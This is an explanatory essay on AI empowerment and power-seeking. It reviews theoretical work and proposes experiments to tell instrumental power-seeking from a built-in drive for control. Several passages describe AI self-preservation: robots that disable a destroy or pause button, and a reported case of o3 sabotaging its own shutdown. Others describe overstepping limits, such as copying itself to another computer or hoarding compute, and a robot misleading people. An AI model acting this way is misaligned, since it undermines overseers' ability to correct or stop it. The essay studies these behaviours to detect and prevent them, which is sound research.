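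One proposal is to give an AI no final goal and have it pursue only the things that most goals require, such as money and working equipment, while trying not to obstruct anyone else's plans. Harms predicts that such an agent would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. Defenders reply that it would do so only if this did not obstruct other agents' plans. Without that restriction, the agent would be very similar to an empowerment maximiser, whose formula contains no term for other agents' plans.

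### When the more empowered state is less useful

If empowerment simply measured usefulness for future goals, an agent seeking power as a means would often make the same choices as an empowerment maximiser. Salge and colleagues proposed a similar idea, the "AI Empowerment Hypothesis", that empowerment motivates behaviour that helps with a range of goals. Ji and colleagues prove a limited version of it in *The Geometry of Empowerment*.

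In their theorem, an agent first learns a repertoire of skills from some state $s$, and only then finds out its goal. The goal gives every state in a finite world a random reward, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The agent picks the skill with the highest expected reward. If $J(s)$ is the reward it can expect on average over all possible goals, and the repertoire is the one that maximises empowerment, then

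$$J(s) \ge \frac{\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad c \approx 0.805$$

with empowerment in natural units, where one bit is 0.693.

Ji and colleagues first prove that the best skill for a goal does at least as well as any single skill and at least as well as the average of all the skills. Choosing the best skill helps a lot if the skills lead to very different places, because the rewards in those places will usually differ. Ji and colleagues then prove that the skills can carry a lot of information only if they lead to sufficiently different places, so high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt.

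But a state with a better guarantee can be worse in practice. Their counterexample compares a state with two destinations the agent is certain to reach if it tries with a state with three destinations, where an attempt succeeds 23 times in 30.

| | Two certain destinations | Three less reliable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1.00 bit | 0.57 bits |
| Guaranteed average reward | 0.34 | 0.20 |
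| Actual average reward | 0.80 | 0.95 |

These rewards depend on the paper's assumption that rewards vary more when there are more destinations. If both states belonged to one world where every destination's reward had a standard deviation of 1, the two certain destinations would be slightly better, with an average reward of 0.56 against 0.55. Raising the success rate for reaching any of the three destinations slightly, to 80%, restores the counterexample, because their average reward rises to 0.59 while empowerment is still only 0.66 bits. In this world, the three destinations give a higher average reward but lower empowerment for any success rate between about 78% and 89%.

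An agent that wants options because it will soon receive a random goal should therefore go to the state with three destinations, while an empowerment maximiser should go to the state with two. The difference can be much larger once the agent knows its goal, because the state with two certain destinations is useless if only the third destination matters.

The guarantee also assumes that every state is equally likely to matter. It weakens if the reward varies less than the theorem assumes in some direction (some weighted combination of states). If the least variable direction has a hundredth of the assumed variance, the guarantee falls to a tenth of its original size, and if it has none, the guarantee disappears. Real goals are usually uneven like this. For example, someone furnishing a flat cares about a few rooms and very little about most other places they could reach.

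### Does improving at a task maximise empowerment?

Hayashi and Takahashi see a closer connection between pursuing rewards and pursuing control. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable model of its world and every course of action. No computer could run it. A related agent, Self-AIXI, learns to predict its own behaviour instead of searching through all possible plans.

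They split an estimate of Self-AIXI's empowerment into two parts. For a single step, it is

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}} = I - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \zeta)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy, $\zeta$ is the agent's current policy, and the divergence between them is the policy gap. $I$ is the information that actions carry about what happens next. As the agent learns, the gap shrinks to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the agent's empowerment is then maximal, so an agent that learns to collect rewards perfectly also maximises empowerment.

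This conclusion is too strong, as the example of the panel with two buttons and a lamp shows. Suppose only the green button gives a reward, and the agent starts by pressing green and red half the time each. The optimal policy always presses green, so the gap is $\log_2(1/0.5)$, or one bit. Once the agent has learned to press only green, the gap is zero.

If $I$ means channel capacity, it is one bit throughout, because each button always determines the colour of the lamp. The estimate rises from zero to the correct value of one bit, but the agent gains no control.

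If $I$ instead means the information sent by the optimal policy's own actions, it is zero throughout, because that policy always presses green and an observer who knows the policy learns nothing from the lamp. As the gap closes, the estimate rises from minus one bit to zero, which is the perfect agent's effective empowerment. On both readings, closing the gap only tightens the estimate and gives the agent no reason to look for a panel with more buttons.

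Hayashi and Takahashi's simpler example, the choice between two regions with the same reward, still holds despite this objection if the agent receives an explicit bonus for empowerment. But they also say that designers can fade the bonus until the ordinary reward dominates, and that the agent then comes to perform as well as AIXI. If it still seeks power when planning, it does so as a means to that reward. The agent has a separate drive for control only while the bonus lasts, at least if it always optimises its current objective.

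### Doubts about instrumental power-seeking

Tarsney thinks the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal is partly true, but doubts how much it helps to predict behaviour. Tarsney considers agents that maximise expected utility and whose goals are chosen at random, without favouring any outcome. Tarsney proves that, in many situations, we can't rank an agent's options by power, on any suitable definition, without knowing more about its goals.

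Suppose an agent in the state with two destinations always reaches the one it chooses, while an agent in the state with three succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise ends up at either of the others with equal probability. If exactly one of the three destinations is worth reaching, and each is equally likely to be the one, the agent reaches it 67% of the time from the first state and 80% from the second. If two are worth reaching, the agent reaches one of them 100% of the time from the first state and 90% from the second. Which state is more useful therefore depends on how many destinations satisfy the agent's goal, even though neither case favours a particular destination in advance.

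A terminal drive for control avoids this problem. Once designers have fixed the horizon and the observations that count, every state has an empowerment value, so the agent can always rank its options. It ranks the two certain destinations first, regardless of what anyone might want to do there. Its behaviour may still be hard to predict, because someone has to work out the ranking, and the top state may contain only a large notebook.

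Tarsney adds that instrumental convergence is more informative about agents that have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome could satisfy any goal, so the details of its goal would matter less. This makes the two motives harder to tell apart in these agents, where the stakes are highest.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a different objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Agents may not pursue power even if it would help them achieve many of their goals. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about the welfare of others, fairness and the law. And agents that pursue power may not pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad argues that warnings of catastrophe need the much stronger claim that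 agents would go that far, and that the usual arguments do not establish it.

A pure empowerment maximiser would not find power useful without also pursuing it, because power is its goal. It has no other values to weigh against power, so Thorstad's point about competing values applies only if designers combine empowerment with something else. How far the agent would go is still uncertain. It may stop preferring more power beyond some point in a small world, it may settle for controlling a toy, or rivals may make further gains too difficult.

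Thorstad also argues that modern language models understand human wishes well enough to avoid crude misreadings of their instructions. When Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer sooner, it refused and gave moral reasons. A refusal in conversation is limited evidence about what an agent would do during a long task. Thorstad's argument also offers little reassurance about a built-in drive for control, because an empowerment maximiser could understand human wishes perfectly and still have no reason to follow them.

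### A means that becomes an end

Training can also turn a means into an end without the designer intending it. Thorstad describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects capable systems with much broader training to make fewer such mistakes.

Alex Turner, who was lead author on the power-seeking theorems, expects something similar to happen with power. He argues in *Intrinsic Power-Seeking* that people will train AI agents to complete tasks reliably, and that many tasks involve gaining some kind of power. Training will therefore repeatedly reinforce whatever parts of the network lead the agent to gain it. Those parts may come to favour power for the AI's own sake, even when it does nothing for the user. Turner calls this outcome likely in the essay,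 but gives it only a "decent chance" in a shorter version he posted on a forum.

In a mild case, an AI with a built-in drive for control might habitually reserve a little more computing power than it needs. In a serious one, it might copy itself to another computer "just in case" and say that this helps it serve its user. It need not have a long-term plan, and it might even care about people.

Turner points out that ordinary feedback could not easily prevent this. An AI that gains power temporarily for an assigned task takes the same actions as one that gains it for itself, so rewarding those actions may strengthen either motive. Turner therefore prefers feedback that depends on activity inside the network.

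The essayist Gwern Branwen sees no difference between a built-in drive for power and ordinary instrumental power-seeking. He argues that savings, insurance and a little spare computing power are prudent for any agent that has to deal with surprises, even if it can't say what it will use them for. He adds that every agent must, at some level, contain parts that simply act. A muscle, for example, contracts in response to a nerve signal without evaluating the movement's purpose. In the discussion of *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, another reader relays Turner's reply that the claim is about the agent as a whole coming to desire power, not about each small part carrying out its share of a larger plan.

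Gwern is right that spare capacity alone does not reveal a motive. Turner predicts that agents will be unusually easy to steer towards power and will seek it in unfamiliar situations without any apparent larger plan. Gwern would expect both from any flexible agent, so these predictions are little help in identifying the motive either. A better test would be to observe agents in situations where more power clearly has no further use. For example, when a user closes the account and no more tasks will come, a prudent agent should stop buying computing power, while an agent that values power for itself should continue if it can.

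Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests how the restraint might disappear. It discusses AI systems that behave well in training only because this serves some hidden long-term goal. Such a system needs an internal check that makes it stop behaving well when doing so no longer serves the goal. If training never triggers the check, the check may disappear, leaving a system that values success in training for its own sake. A rule of gaining power only while the task needs it could disappear in the same way if every training task needs power. Training that includes tasks where extra power is useless or has drawbacks would keep the rule in use.

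A fading empowerment bonus raises the same difficulty from the other direction, since here the drive is present from the start and designers want to get rid of it. Suppose an agent receives one point for finishing a task, but finishing permanently costs it three bits of empowerment. It also receives a bonus of $\beta$ points per bit at every step. Finishing is worthwhile only if

$$1 > \frac{3\beta}{1-\gamma}$$

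At $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent has a reason to finish only if $\beta$ is below 0.0033. If designers start with $\beta = 0.1$ and lower it steadily to zero, this condition holds only during the last 3.3% of training. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the agent has a reason to finish only during the last 0.33%. A patient agent may therefore spend nearly all its training learning to protect its position.

An ideal agent that replanned from scratch would lose the drive as soon as $\beta$ reached zero. A neural network might not, because training changes only behavior that affects the new reward. The agent may learn to finish the task, which now earns reward, but if carrying spare tools doesn't lower the reward, training won't discourage the habit. Designers could check whether the trained agent still collects tools when its task is finished and taking them carries no penalty.

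### A robot that gathers power for people

An agent can also have control written into its objective and still want its own power only as a means, if the control that counts is someone else's. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a robot that tries to increase human power and share it fairly. Instead of distinguishable outcomes, they count goals that people could achieve. For one person, power in bits is

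$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g^{\,2}$$

where $C_g$ is the probability that the person would achieve goal $g$ if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. Someone who could immediately achieve any of eight goals for certain has three bits. With only a 50% chance of achieving whichever one they chose, they have one bit, because the formula favours reliability. It also uses a model of how people really behave, mistakes included.

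Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. They prove that, for most settings of their model, the robot disables the destroy button but leaves the pause button working. It also disables the pause button if people are too likely to use either button, or if they depend on the robot too much.

A simpler version shows why. Suppose that people have 6 bits of power with the robot's help and 4 bits without it, and that a working pause button adds one bit for as long as they can use it. The robot maximises the discounted sum of their power. If people would keep the robot paused for a fraction $p$ of the time, and can always restart it, they average $7(1-p) + 5p$ bits with the button. This is more than the 6 bits they would have without the button whenever $p$ is below one half.

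Destruction is much more costly because nobody can reverse it. If people would press the button with probability $q$ at each step, the robot should leave it working only if

$$q < \frac{1-\gamma}{2\gamma}$$

which is about 0.5% at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.05% at $\gamma = 0.999$. A patient robot is therefore more likely to disable the button, just like a patient robot that wants control for itself. The 2 in the formula is the number of bits that people gain from the robot's help. If its help became worthless, the limit would disappear and the robot would have no reason to protect itself. A robot rewarded for its own control would still have the same reason as before.

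A robot whose objective counts human power would seek its own power only as a means, but it may still end up with a great deal. Heitzig and Potham expect that it might do research to empower people and make discoveries that only it could understand, so its own power would grow faster than theirs. They also warn that it might mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs helped those people achieve more.

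### Having control and seeking it

An agent may have a lot of control without any drive to get it. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* measures how strongly a language-model agent's actions influence later states, using only records of what the agent observed and did. The researchers told the agents to reach particular positions in a small grid or to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, but the calculation did not use these goals or the rewards.

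In these games, the estimates agreed fairly well with exact calculations (rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94). As the puzzles became harder, both effective empowerment (as a share of the theoretical maximum) and success fell. These results support the proposal to use empowerment as a rough measure of ability. Empowerment does not show what an agent wants, since an agent that only follows instructions can have high empowerment if it follows them competently.

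An agent's effective empowerment can also change when neither its abilities nor its motives do. Suppose an agent can reliably go to any of eight rooms. If its user sends it to a random room each time, its first choice of route determines which of the eight rooms it reaches, and its effective empowerment is three bits. If the user always sends it to the kitchen, its action never varies, and its effective empowerment is zero. To find out whether the agent seeks control, researchers would have to give it a chance to gain control by doing its assigned task less well.

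EA Crux Project's *Power-Seeking AI*, a secondary summary, reports that o3, a language model OpenAI released in 2025, sabotaged its own shutdown in 79% of runs when it had no explicit instruction to allow shutdown, and in 7% when it did. OpenAI had not trained o3 to maximise empowerment.

A strong terminal drive for control does not easily explain the difference between the two figures on its own. The instruction does not change how much control the model would lose, so a pure empowerment maximiser should resist about as often in both cases, unless it expected a penalty for disobeying. A desire to finish the assigned work explains the difference better, since the model may treat shutdown as an obstacle to that work unless the instruction makes it part of the job. The model may also have been unsure what its users wanted.

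The remaining 7% is harder to interpret. The model may have overlooked the instruction or given the task priority over it, or training may have left it with a weak drive of the kind Turner describes. The EA Crux Project summary also contrasts o3's 79% with 0% for models that Anthropic trained using Constitutional AI, a method based on written principles. It attributes the difference to the training method, but models from two companies differ in many other ways.

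A follow-up test could let the model finish its work before the shutdown and tell it that no more work will come. A model that had resisted in order to complete its task should then largely stop resisting, while one that valued control for its own sake should resist as before. Researchers could also let the model pass its unfinished work to another system. A model that cared only about the work should accept a reliable replacement, but an empowerment maximiser should still resist because it would lose all its control.
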